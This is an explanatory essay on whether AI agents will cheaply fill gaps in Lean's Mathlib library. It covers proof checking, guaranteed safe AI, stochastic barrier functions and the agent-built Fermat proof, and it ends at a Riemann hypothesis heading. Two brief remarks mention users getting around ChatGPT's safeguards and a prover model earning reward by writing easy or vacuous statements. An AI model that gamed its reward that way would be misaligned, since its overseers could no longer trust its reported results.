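# Whether AI Will Make Gaps in Formal Mathematics Libraries Cheap to Fill

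## What it takes to fill a gap in a formal library

Formal mathematics is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step of a proof. The programs that do this are called proof assistants, and people have used them to verify theorems, compilers and operating systems. Lean is a proof assistant and a programming language in which users write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Most projects build on a library, a shared collection of mathematics that other people have already written and checked. Lean's main library is Mathlib.

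A library gap is a definition or theorem that a project needs but Mathlib lacks. Somebody has to write the missing mathematics before the project can go on. This used to take a specialist months or years, but AI models now write Lean code too, so the work may be getting much easier. This matters a lot for applied mathematics, which formal libraries cover only in part. Any proof about a physical machine uses applied mathematics, including the safety proofs for AI systems that are the goal of a research programme called guaranteed safe AI.

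### One definition, one theorem, one proof

The code below adapts a small example from the standard Lean textbook, in the chapter *Quantifiers and Equality* of Theorem Proving in Lean 4.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
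```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2k. The next two lines state the theorem that if m and n are even, then so is m + n. The rest is the proof, which takes the j for which m = 2j and the k for which n = 2k, and uses j + k to show that m + n is even. To prove that m + n = 2(j + k), the command `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces m with 2j and n with 2k and applies the distributive law, which is named `Nat.mul_add` in Lean's library. Even this small proof depends on the library, which would have a gap if nobody had proved the distributive law.

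Lean expands the short text into a fully explicit proof, and a small component called the kernel checks that proof against the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel is a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Commands like `rw` are outside the kernel and can have bugs, and an AI model that writes a proof can make mistakes. The kernel still rejects wrong proofs, so even an unreliable author can be useful.

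If we now change the 2 in the definition to a 3 and leave the rest alone, the kernel still accepts the proof, because the distributive law works just as well for 3. But the theorem is now about multiples of three, so 9 counts as "even" and 4 does not. Lean doesn't check that the name `IsEven` matches what people mean by even. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore separates whether a theorem has a valid proof, which Lean can settle, from what the theorem means, which it cannot.

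A formal statement is faithful if it means what its informal source means. It can be unfaithful in several ways. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* has a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, which assumes that p is prime and that p = 4. No number satisfies both assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true. Lean's conventions can also change the meaning of a correctly copied formula. Mathlib's real functions return a value for every input, even where mathematicians leave them undefined. For example, log 0 is 0. For positive x, exp(½ log x) equals √x, but at x = 0 it equals exp(0) = 1, while the square root is 0.

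### Placeholders and axioms

Someone who does not have a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean gives a warning and continues, so people can plan a large project before they finish its parts. But a theorem can look complete in the editor while another theorem it relies on still has a `sorry` in it. The command `#print axioms` finds these cases because it lists every axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof) that a theorem depends on, and `sorry` counts as one.

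A finished theorem in Lean normally depends on at most three standard axioms. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third applies when objects are grouped by a relation, and makes related objects equal in the grouped version. A project can also add its own axioms, but theorems that use them are reliable only if those axioms are sound.

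A team that runs into a missing theorem can go on without proving it by leaving a `sorry`, declaring the theorem as an axiom, or adding it to the assumptions of the result it wants to prove. `#print axioms` reveals a `sorry` or an added axiom, but it does not list a theorem's assumptions, which a reader has to find in the statement. A "sorry-free" project can therefore still contain results that rest on unproved assumptions. The lecture notes describe a Lean project with no `sorry` and no added axioms in which some results, which the project openly labels as conditional, depend on a condition that nobody has shown can hold.

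The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberate attempts to cheat, and recommends checking them with a stricter tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a file of theorem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted file proves exactly those statements, using the same definitions and only axioms from an agreed list. It can also check the result with several independently written kernels. A person still has to read the original statements and everything they refer to.

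### Mathlib and its interfaces

Mathlib began in 2017. By July 2026 it held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions from 772 contributors, in well over two million lines of code. Its maintainers want one library in which any part can use any other, so the exact form of a definition matters well beyond its own file.

Mathlib defines "even" differently from the example above. In LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even*, a browsable copy of the library file, a is even if a = r + r for some r. This definition needs neither multiplication nor the number 2, so it applies to anything with an addition. It also has the same shape as the definition of a square, a = r · r, so Mathlib's contributors write most of the lemmas once, for squares, and use a command to generate the versions for even elements. For example, the command turns the lemma that a product of two squares is a square into the lemma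 that a sum of two even numbers is even. Mathlib used to define "even" as a = 2 · c, and according to a comment in the file, several proofs needed an extra step after the switch.

People who use `Even` seldom look at its definition. They work with the lemmas about it, which form its interface, or API. Mathlib has one lemma that a natural number is even exactly when it leaves remainder 0 on division by 2, and another that m + n is even exactly when m and n are both even or both odd. Without an interface, every later proof has to go back to the definition. The lemmas also help test the definition. If someone had typed 3 instead of 2 in it, the remainder lemma would be false and no one could prove it.

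Agreeing on all this takes discussion, even for a notion from primary school. In a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2020), from the Lean community's discussion site, a user had found three ways to express that n is even: 2 divides n, n has remainder 0 when divided by 2, or `even n`. Reid Barton replied that `even n` should be the answer, since it existed. The user then pointed out that a lemma in the file that defined `even` used divisibility instead.

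### The jobs in filling a gap

When a library has all the definitions and lacks one theorem, anyone can state the theorem and only the proof is missing. The gap is harder to fill when definitions are missing, because the project can't state the result it is after. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory as a tower, with primitive notions and axioms at the bottom, then definitions built from them, then notation and supporting lemmas, and the target theorems on top. It gives numerical analysis as an area where Mathlib's support is so thin that most of the work is in the lower layers. The Liquid Tensor Experiment, a Lean project that began in 2020 and took a year and a half, had to formalize large parts of condensed mathematics, a young field, before it could state its target theorem.

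Filling a gap properly involves at least seven jobs, and the kernel helps with them very unequally.

| Job | What it produces | What the kernel can check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose definitions | Formal versions of the concepts | That they are well formed |
| State theorems | Formal versions of the claims | That they are well formed |
| Prove the theorems | Proofs | That they are correct |
| Build an interface | Lemmas and notation for later users | That the lemmas are true, not that they are the useful ones |
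| Review | A decision to accept, change or reject | Nothing beyond the proofs |
| Maintain | Code that works with new versions of Lean and Mathlib | That the proofs still go through |
| Justify the model (applied work only) | Reasons to think the mathematics describes the real system | Nothing |

The jobs overlap in practice. A painful proof is often the first sign of a poor definition, and people go back and change it.

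Every contribution to Mathlib goes through human review, because a correct proof can still be a bad addition. In *Growing Mathlib* (2025), Baanen, Ballard and colleagues write as maintainers that most pieces of mathematics can be formalized in several ways, some much easier to use than others, and that choosing well takes expert knowledge. In 2025 the library had around 30 maintainers, many with teaching and administrative duties, and about 1,500 open contributions. Over the preceding year, reviewers who were not maintainers had approved about one in three contributions before a maintainer accepted them.

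Code needs maintenance for as long as anyone wants to use it. Mathlib's contributors constantly rename, generalize and reorganize parts of the library, and code for one version may not compile with the next. The worst case so far was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are incompatible languages. The community converted on the order of a million lines in ten months and left more than 5,000 notes in the code where a faithful translation had not worked, about 1,500 of which remained in 2025. Changes to basic definitions also affect everyone's computing time. Baanen and colleagues report that the whole library compiled 6% faster after Yuyang Zhao separated the order from the algebra in Mathlib's definitions of ordered algebraic structures.

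A project can avoid upkeep by freezing its versions of Lean and Mathlib. Its proofs stay valid, but they become steadily harder to combine with anything newer. This may be reasonable for a one-off result, but it is a bad choice for a part that other people are supposed to build on.

The model needs to be justified only when a theorem is meant to describe something physical. Suppose a vehicle brakes from speed v on a road with friction coefficient μ. If μ is constant and nothing else slows the vehicle, it stops after a distance of v²/(2μg), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Lean can check that derivation down to the axioms, but someone who knows about tyres has to judge whether μ stays constant on a wet road and, if it doesn't, whether the error matters.

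### Three kinds of autoformalization

Autoformalization is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language, and the word covers tasks of very different sizes.

Autoformalizing a statement means translating a sentence such as "the square root of 2 is irrational" into a Lean theorem without a proof. The difficulty is making the translation faithful, which the kernel can't check. Autoformalizing a proof means producing a proof that the kernel accepts for a statement that is already fixed. This is difficult because it requires searching an enormous number of possible proofs, though checking any one of them takes little computation. Min and colleagues also distinguish translating a particular written argument step by step from finding any proof at all, which they call theorem proving. That distinction is important to someone who wants to know whether a published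 argument is sound, but mostly not to someone filling a library gap, since any correct proof will do.

Autoformalizing a theory means producing its axioms, definitions, notation, lemmas, theorems, proofs, and the links between them as one coherent library. Filling a library gap in an undeveloped area requires this. In a halfway arrangement, people write a blueprint, a plan that breaks a big theorem into small lemmas and records which depend on which, and AI formalizes the lemmas one at a time. Min and colleagues class this as only partly theory-level, because experts still break down the theorem and Mathlib supplies the definitions.

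### The disagreement, and what "cheap" means

Some people expect library gaps to stop mattering because AI systems will fill them on request. When a project needs a missing theory, the system would write the definitions, state the theorems and prove them, and the kernel would reject whatever is wrong. Mathlib's current contents would then be a poor guide to what people can verify in the future, and the main limit would be the computing budget.

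The reply is that filling a gap takes more than writing proofs. Someone has to choose definitions that capture the right concept and that other mathematics can use, keep thousands of them consistent with each other, and decide whether a set of equations describes a real machine. The kernel cannot reject a bad choice in any of these tasks, and a mistake in the foundations affects everything built on them. On this view, AI will produce a great deal of formal mathematics, but expert judgment will stay scarce.

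Both sides could be right, because "cheap" can refer to money, calendar time or hours of expert attention. In the past these rose together. By Min and colleagues' figures, formalizing the Four Color Theorem took five years, the odd order theorem six and the Kepler conjecture eleven, and they regard expert labour as the dominant cost. With AI, one can fall while another stays high. A thousand agents (AI models that work over many steps with tools such as the Lean checker) may finish in a week what took a team years, but run up a large computing bill. Or the code may cost almost nothing to produce, but months may pass before one of the few people able to judge its definitions reviews it. The work required also depends on whether the result will be used once in one project or become part of a library that strangers rely on, because a private file can skip most of the review and upkeep.

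The question is how much money, time and expert attention each of the seven jobs takes in late 2026 when AI does most of the writing, and how often the result is usable.

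## The mathematics that safety proofs need and libraries lack

The safety proofs sought in guaranteed safe AI research draw on probability, differential equations and control theory, which Mathlib covers much less fully than algebra.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues gave the programme its name and usual form in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

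A guaranteed safe system would come with a quantitative guarantee, which has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces checkable evidence, ideally a formal proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover the car's other components, nearby road users, the road and the weather.

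Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give. World models range from a black-box simulator trained on data to a model formally proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc tests at level 1 to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure at level 9. At level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of software takes highly specialised labour, but they say AI could do much of it. Their proposal relied on AI to fill library gaps from the start. One route they sketch is to have AI models translate all of the mathematics and computer science literature into a formal language and train a prover on the result.

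The world may be too complicated to model. Proponents reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, that a world model at least makes them explicit, and that the guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

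### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027, and Dalrymple was its first director. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* describes the original aim, a "gatekeeper" AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

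In 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI models for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities he wanted would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the team to theory and software tools. It also dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems (physical systems under computer control) and made cybersecurity its first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announced a call, open until 1 July 2026, for teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. ARIA is in effect betting that the AI companies' own models will write the proofs, but that the languages for describing real systems still need separate work.

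In *Safeguarded AI*, her May 2026 thesis as the new director, Ammann says those languages should combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and handle both randomness and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. The systems she lists for modelling include medical-device controllers, energy grids and spacecraft. The kinds of safety evidence she names include barrier functions and supermartingales.

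### A worked example

Take a system whose state X changes according to

dX = f(X) dt + s(X) dW.

X could be a drone's deviation from its planned height. Over a short time dt, X changes by f(X) dt plus a random push s(X) dW. The function f includes the effect of the AI controller's action in each state. W is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random noise. It starts at 0, has continuous paths, and changes independently over separate periods. Its change over a period of length h has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance h.

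The system starts at x₀, and some states form an unsafe set U, which includes its own boundary. We want a bound on the probability that X ever enters U. A barrier function B gives one if it meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every x in U.
- B(X) does not increase in expectation while X is outside U.

When X is a single number, the third condition is the inequality

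LB(x) = f(x) B′(x) + ½ s(x)² B″(x) ≤ 0 for every x outside U.

LB(x) is the expected rate of change of B(X) when the state is x. The second derivative appears because noise pushes the state up as often as down, and where B curves upwards, a push in one direction raises B by more than an equal push in the other lowers it.

Assume that f, s and the first two derivatives of B are continuous. Itô's formula, which is the chain rule of stochastic calculus, then gives

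B(Xₜ) = B(x₀) + ∫₀ᵗ LB(Xᵣ) dr + ∫₀ᵗ B′(Xᵣ) s(Xᵣ) dWᵣ.

The last term is a stochastic integral. It adds up the random pushes, each multiplied by a weight B′(X)s(X) that depends only on what has happened so far. Each push averages zero whatever came before it, so the integral has expectation zero as long as the weights stay bounded.

To keep them bounded, stop the process at a random time T, the earliest of three moments: a fixed time t, the first time X enters U, and the first time |X| reaches some large number n. Until T the weights are bounded and LB ≤ 0, so taking expectations gives E[B(X_T)] ≤ B(x₀). If the process stopped because it entered U, then B(X_T) is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Its expectation is therefore at least the probability of having entered U:

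P(X enters U by time t, before |X| exceeds n) ≤ E[B(X_T)] ≤ B(x₀).

The right-hand side does not depend on n or t. If X cannot run off to infinity in finite time, we can let n and then t grow without limit, which gives

P(X ever enters U) ≤ B(x₀).

Textbooks often shorten the end of this argument. B(X), stopped when X enters U, is a supermartingale, meaning its expected future value, given everything so far, never exceeds its present value. By a general inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at B(x₀) ever reaches 1 is at most B(x₀).

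For example, if f = −1 and s = 1, X drifts steadily down with some noise. Suppose X starts at 0 and every x ≥ 3 is unsafe. The function B(x) = e^(2(x−3)) has B′ = 2B and B″ = 4B, so LB = −2B + 2B = 0 and all three conditions hold. The chance of ever reaching 3 is therefore at most B(0) = e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%.

The check for this system took one line of algebra. The general theorem is the hard part, but once someone has proved it, anyone verifying a system of this kind can use it.

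### What Lean has for this theorem

Lean users would build the theorem from three layers of code. The bottom layer is Mathlib. The middle layer is the BrownianMotion package, which *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) describes. The top layer is a finance library, which is useful here because finance uses the same kind of equation for share prices. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) describes this library, which had about 158,000 lines in November 2026.

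| Concept | What exists in Lean | What the barrier theorem still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation, supermartingales | In Mathlib | Nothing |
| Brownian motion | Construction in the BrownianMotion package | Nothing |
| Stochastic integral | Construction in the finance library | Nothing for one source of noise |
| Solutions of the equation | Existence and uniqueness in the finance library | Continuous paths over long periods |
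| Itô's formula | One-dimensional version in the finance library | The general version for two or more dimensions |
| Stopping times | In the layers below the finance library | The first entry into U, as a stopping time |
| Supermartingale inequality | A related inequality for submartingales | The version above, or the stopping argument |

The most awkward gap is in the solutions. Coelho proves that the equation has exactly one solution over any length of time if f and s are Lipschitz, meaning that their values at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points. But over long periods this solution is only an L² class, in which processes count as the same if their differences don't affect averages over time and outcomes. Moving X into the unsafe set U for a single instant would not change the class, so the class alone does not determine whether X ever enters U.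 The library has a solution with actual paths only over short periods, which must be less than about 0.38 units of time if both Lipschitz constants are 1. This may be fairly easy to fix, because the library already contains a proof that stochastic integrals have versions with continuous paths, and the solution is a sum of integrals.

The limit to one dimension affects almost every real machine, since even a simple model of a drone has a position and a velocity. The finance library proves a product rule for two processes with the same source of noise. Applying that rule repeatedly should be enough when B is a polynomial and one source of noise drives the whole system, but most models have several sources.

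The supermartingale inequality is the smallest of these gaps. Coelho lists an inequality for submartingales, which tend to rise, but B(X) is a supermartingale and tends to fall. The stopping argument above proves the supermartingale version in a few lines on paper.

It is quicker to assume that B(X) is a non-negative supermartingale with continuous paths, but the theorem then loses its connection to f and s. This shortcut is common. Coelho reports that StochBench, a 2026 collection of 450 graduate-level problems about random processes in Lean, assumes the required properties as hypotheses in 336 of the problems because tools such as the stochastic integral were missing.

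The gap has been closing quickly. When the Brownian motion project started, Mathlib did not even have normal distributions in several dimensions. The four people on the project finished the construction in late 2025. *A Machine-Checked Itô Calculus for Brownian Motion* (Coelho, 2026) describes the next step, a stochastic integral and a first version of Itô's formula, completed by June 2026 in roughly 7,900 lines of Lean. That version required the function's first three derivatives to be bounded, which ruled out x² and the exponential barrier function above. The restriction was gone by November. Coelho, an independent researcher, used an AI coding assistant throughout.

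### Differential equations, control and hybrid systems

Many safety proofs leave out the noise and use ordinary differential equations. Mathlib has the basic theory, including the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, which guarantees that a Lipschitz equation has a solution for at least a short time, and Grönwall's inequality, which limits how fast two solutions can move apart. But the solutions of most equations can't be written as formulas, so a computer has to approximate them and someone has to prove a bound on the error. A barrier function that is a trained neural network raises a similar problem, because the inequality LB ≤ 0 must hold at every point outside U and a computer can evaluate it at only finitely many. Both tasks belong to numerical analysis, which Min and colleagues gave as their example of a field with thin support in Mathlib.

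Partial differential equations describe quantities that vary in space as well as time, such as the heat in a battery or the air around a wing. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists them and differential geometry as areas where Mathlib has large gaps. Some results have been formalized outside Mathlib, such as De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory, which Armstrong and Kempe formalized in 2026. It shows that solutions of an important class of these equations are smoother than one might expect.

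Control theory studies how to steer a system towards a goal. In 2025, Mathlib's Control folder contained programming constructs such as monads rather than control theory. The finance library comes close to the subject with a model of a trader who keeps adjusting their buying and selling prices. The trader's best strategy comes from a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, which is also a central tool for controlling machines. Coelho proves a solution to an approximate version of that equation but leaves out the exact one.

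A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes, like a heater that switches on when a room gets cold. If the switches happen at random times, a proof about the system needs the theory of random jumps. The finance library has theorems about processes with jumps, but they assume the process exists, and the only example the library constructs has no jumps. The library also has five standard theorems about Markov chains, which model systems that move at random between separate states, but only as assumptions. One is that such a chain settles into a long-run equilibrium.

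### Isabelle and KeYmaera X

Lean's gaps differ from those of other systems. Isabelle, an older proof assistant with a large archive of formal mathematics, has been strong on ordinary differential equations for years. Fabian Immler built a verified solver in Isabelle and used the solver to check the computations in a famous proof about the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. Lean is ahead in stochastic calculus. According to Coelho, Isabelle's library of martingales does not include the stochastic integral. Coelho's search in June 2026 found no other formal construction of the integral in Lean, Isabelle or Coq.

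KeYmaera X, from André Platzer's research group, is a theorem prover made specifically for hybrid systems. A user describes a system as a program that contains ordinary commands and differential equations, then proves that the system never leaves a safe region. Rules for reasoning about differential equations are built into the prover's logic, including one that resembles the barrier argument without the noise, so the user does not have to develop analysis from its definitions. Platzer and colleagues have applied KeYmaera X and its predecessor to trains and to aircraft collision avoidance. The gaps in Mathlib hardly matter for a system that fits this language, but the language is narrow. It has no Brownian motion, and its users cannot import theorems from Mathlib.

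### Why the library grew unevenly

Mathlib's contributors, many of them pure mathematicians, have mostly formalized what interested them or what they needed for their own projects. Applied subjects also require more groundwork than a result about finite groups, which can start much closer to the axioms. The barrier theorem depends on Itô's formula, which depends on the stochastic integral, which depends on Brownian motion. To construct Brownian motion, Degenne and colleagues first had to prove two theorems about extending measures, develop the theory of normal distributions in general spaces, and prove a theorem that gives continuous paths.

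Probability was also awkward to write in Lean. On paper, calling X a random variable implies that it is measurable, a technical condition that makes its probabilities well defined. In Lean, measurability was a separate hypothesis that users had to supply repeatedly in routine calculations. Degenne and colleagues found this so tedious that they added definitions to Mathlib that let people work with random variables more as they would on paper.

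Getting finished work into Mathlib takes time as well. The Brownian motion project aimed for the generality that Mathlib's maintainers like, so it proved its theorem on continuous paths for a wide class of time sets, not only for an interval. The team was still moving its code into Mathlib in December 2025. In November 2026, Mathlib had the definition of pre-Brownian motion, which has the same finite-dimensional distributions as Brownian motion but not necessarily continuous paths. The construction of Brownian motion was still in the project's separate package.

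For some of the systems ARIA has in mind, the mathematics is unfinished even on paper. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* describes a project led by Jade Master, with £279,000 from ARIA, on a type of Petri net. In these diagrams, tokens carrying data move between places, partly at random. They can describe power grids or supply chains. The team is developing a control theory for them and a way to check their properties, comparable to what already exists for equations like the one above. Its first method relies on random sampling, and it has yet to develop a logic for optimizing a model against a safety specification. Master expects the theory to still need work when ARIA's programme ends in November 2027. Until someone develops that theory, an AI system has no textbook to translate into Lean, so filling the gap requires new research.

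## AI proofs of single large theorems

Most of stochastic calculus is in textbooks, so filling that gap mostly means writing known mathematics in Lean. AI now writes the proofs, the longest part of this work, on a scale no human team has matched. In August 2026 a group of AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In November a mathematician working with AI released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

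### Proposing, checking and repairing

An AI model that proves theorems in Lean works in a loop. It proposes a proof or a single step, Lean returns an error or the part that remains to be shown, and the model tries again with that information. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, and suppose the model's first attempt leaves out the distributive law:

```lean
⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk]⟩
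```

Lean rejects this and shows the equation that still lacks a proof, `2 * j + 2 * k = 2 * (j + k)`. The model can infer from the equation that both replacements worked. Adding `Nat.mul_add` to the list completes the proof. For harder theorems, many systems also search Mathlib for useful lemmas and split the theorem into smaller ones.

A reliable checker makes it worthwhile to attempt a proof many times. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and checking them in Lean will identify it. If the checker wrongly accepted 1% of bad proofs, about half of the proofs it accepted would be wrong, and making more attempts wouldn't change that proportion.

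Lean's automatic checking also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for good outputs and becomes more likely to produce similar ones. If the reward depends on whether Lean accepts a proof, developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts without paying people to grade them, and a proof that looks convincing but fails the check gets no reward. The statement must be fixed, however, because a model that also writes the statement can get the reward by choosing an easy or vacuous one.

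### From olympiad problems to research mathematics

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied this method to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together with a separate system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. One of AlphaProof's Lean proofs was for a problem that only 5 of 609 contestants had solved.

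Progress after that was quick, especially on PutnamBench, a set of 672 Lean problems from an undergraduate competition. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 problems in April 2025, when the set was slightly smaller, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 that August, and a system called Aleph solved 668 in January 2026. These benchmarks supply the statements and mostly rely on definitions already in Mathlib, so they don't test whether AI can develop a missing theory.

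A project on sphere packing came closer to that. The sphere-packing problem is to find how much of a space identical balls can fill without overlapping. Maryna Viazovska solved it in dimension 8 and, with colleagues, in dimension 24, and received a Fields Medal in 2022. In early 2026 Gauss, an AI agent from the startup Math, Inc., helped finish a Lean version of both proofs. According to Live Science's *AI just verified a proof that earned one of math's most prestigious prizes*, the project team had expected the remaining work in dimension 8 to take months, and Gauss did it in days. But the team had already written the blueprint, planned the overall structure and made sure the right concepts were in place.

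### Why the first Fermat attempts failed

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has £1 million over five years to formalize a more modern proof in Lean. He promised his funder only to reduce the theorem to results known by the 1980s. The AI company Anthropic released a complete formal proof in September 2026.

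The early attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026) by DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that built the platform Anthropic adopted next. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, comes from these attempts.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes that platform and explains why the obvious method, having many agents replace each `sorry` with a proof in a shared set of files, fails. The agents interfere with one another's edits, and Lean has to recompile every file that depends on a changed one, which is slow in a large project.

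Prove2Me stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, and a proof may use statements that nobody has proved yet. Suppose one agent proves that theorem T follows from lemmas A, B and C. The three lemmas then become separate tasks that other agents can work on without loading T. An agent may split A further in the same way. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so work on the lemmas can't invalidate the proof of T. When the last lemma has a proof, the platform marks T as proved.

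The result is a dependency graph, a network of which statements rely on which others. The agents used it to choose what to prove next. The graph also stored the project's state, so no agent had to remember it. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which lets agents search for an existing lemma before writing a new one.

DAPLab concludes in a September 2026 post that the environment in which agents work matters as much as the model. The improvement after the switch to Prove2Me supports this, but the switch wasn't a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that in their own, smaller projects they can't separate the platform's effect from that of stronger models.

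### The 11-day run

The successful run began on 7 August 2026 and used dozens of Claude agents. They ran on a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, rather than a specialised prover. ARIA was counting on general-purpose models to do this kind of work when it cancelled its competition for specialised models.

The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's proof by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The proof starts from a supposed solution to aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, for some prime p, and uses it to build an elliptic curve, which is a curve with an equation like y² = x³ + 1. Wiles showed that this curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. A theorem by Ribet implies that there would then also be a simpler modular form of a kind that does not exist, so the equation has no solution. The proof also relies on deep theorems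 by Mazur and by Langlands and Tunnell, and the agents had to formalize the cases of these theorems that it uses.

The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's argument, but they finished it that evening. They had about 2,100 theorems after two days and more than 10,000 on the sixth day. They proved the last open statement at 10 pm on 17 August.

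The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files, and 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments).

Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it. On the ninth day they found a false statement in one branch of the proof, corrected it, and completed the whole branch less than three hours later. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued for one case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any agent had started a proof.

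A different lemma got through review because the reviewer cancelled r from both sides of an equation, which was invalid because r times a nonzero point can be zero in that setting. Lean would not have accepted a proof that relied on this mistake. The reviews mattered because they kept agents from building on statements that no one could prove, or working for days to prove them.

People wrote no Lean or mathematics for the run except the one-line statement of the goal. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia built Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They used the published proof and Mathlib, and they adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from flt-regular, an earlier Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for certain prime exponents. Buzzard points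 out in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that the new argument covers only primes from 17 upwards and that flt-regular covers the smaller odd primes.

A "proved" mark on Prove2Me doesn't rule out circular reasoning, because the platform checks each proof only against the statements it uses. If A's proof used B and B's proof used A, both would pass. Anthropic therefore recompiled everything outside the platform as a single Lean project, which depends on only the three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the statement was the intended one, and an independently written kernel accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself. Compiling took nearly 20 times as long as for Mathlib, on a machine with 96 cores.

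Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million. The output tokens alone would cost that much only at about £167 per million, but the agents' reading, the failed attempts and the computing time for Lean would add to the cost.

Smaller theorems take far fewer resources to formalize. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. In a project closer to applied mathematics, Chen and colleagues report formalizing a theorem about exact matrix completion, the task of recovering a whole table of numbers from a sample of its entries. Nine agents wrote 81,000 lines in 16 days, using subscriptions that cost about $600. Subscriptions have a flat rate, so the computing may have cost the AI companies more than that.

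### Whether others can build on the Fermat code

Buzzard thinks mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from the run, since he was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right, but he was impressed by what it showed about autoformalization. In a comment published by Anthropic, he said that the products of AI autoformalization are "now robust enough to be built upon", and he based this on the proof's many layers. Errors in AI-written definitions and lemmas could have made the higher layers impossible to prove, but the agents built tens of thousands of theorems on top of one another and reached the goal.

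Those agents all worked on one project with one goal, though. Anthropic notes that the code is not yet ready for Mathlib, and its account of the run includes a frank assessment by Claude. The versions of Ribet's theorem and the other deep results are special cases that suffice for Fermat, while Mathlib's maintainers want the general theorems. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Anthropic also published the code without comments because the agents' comments mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

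The code also takes a lot of work to keep current. An upgrade from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 26% of the main proof files, and 19% needed individual repair. In its assessment, Claude suggests that people could still use the files as a reference when they develop theories that Mathlib lacks, such as those of modular curves and Hecke algebras.

Buzzard had promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write an interactive document in which people can explore the modern proof. The Anthropic run did neither, so his project continues.

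### The Riemann hypothesis

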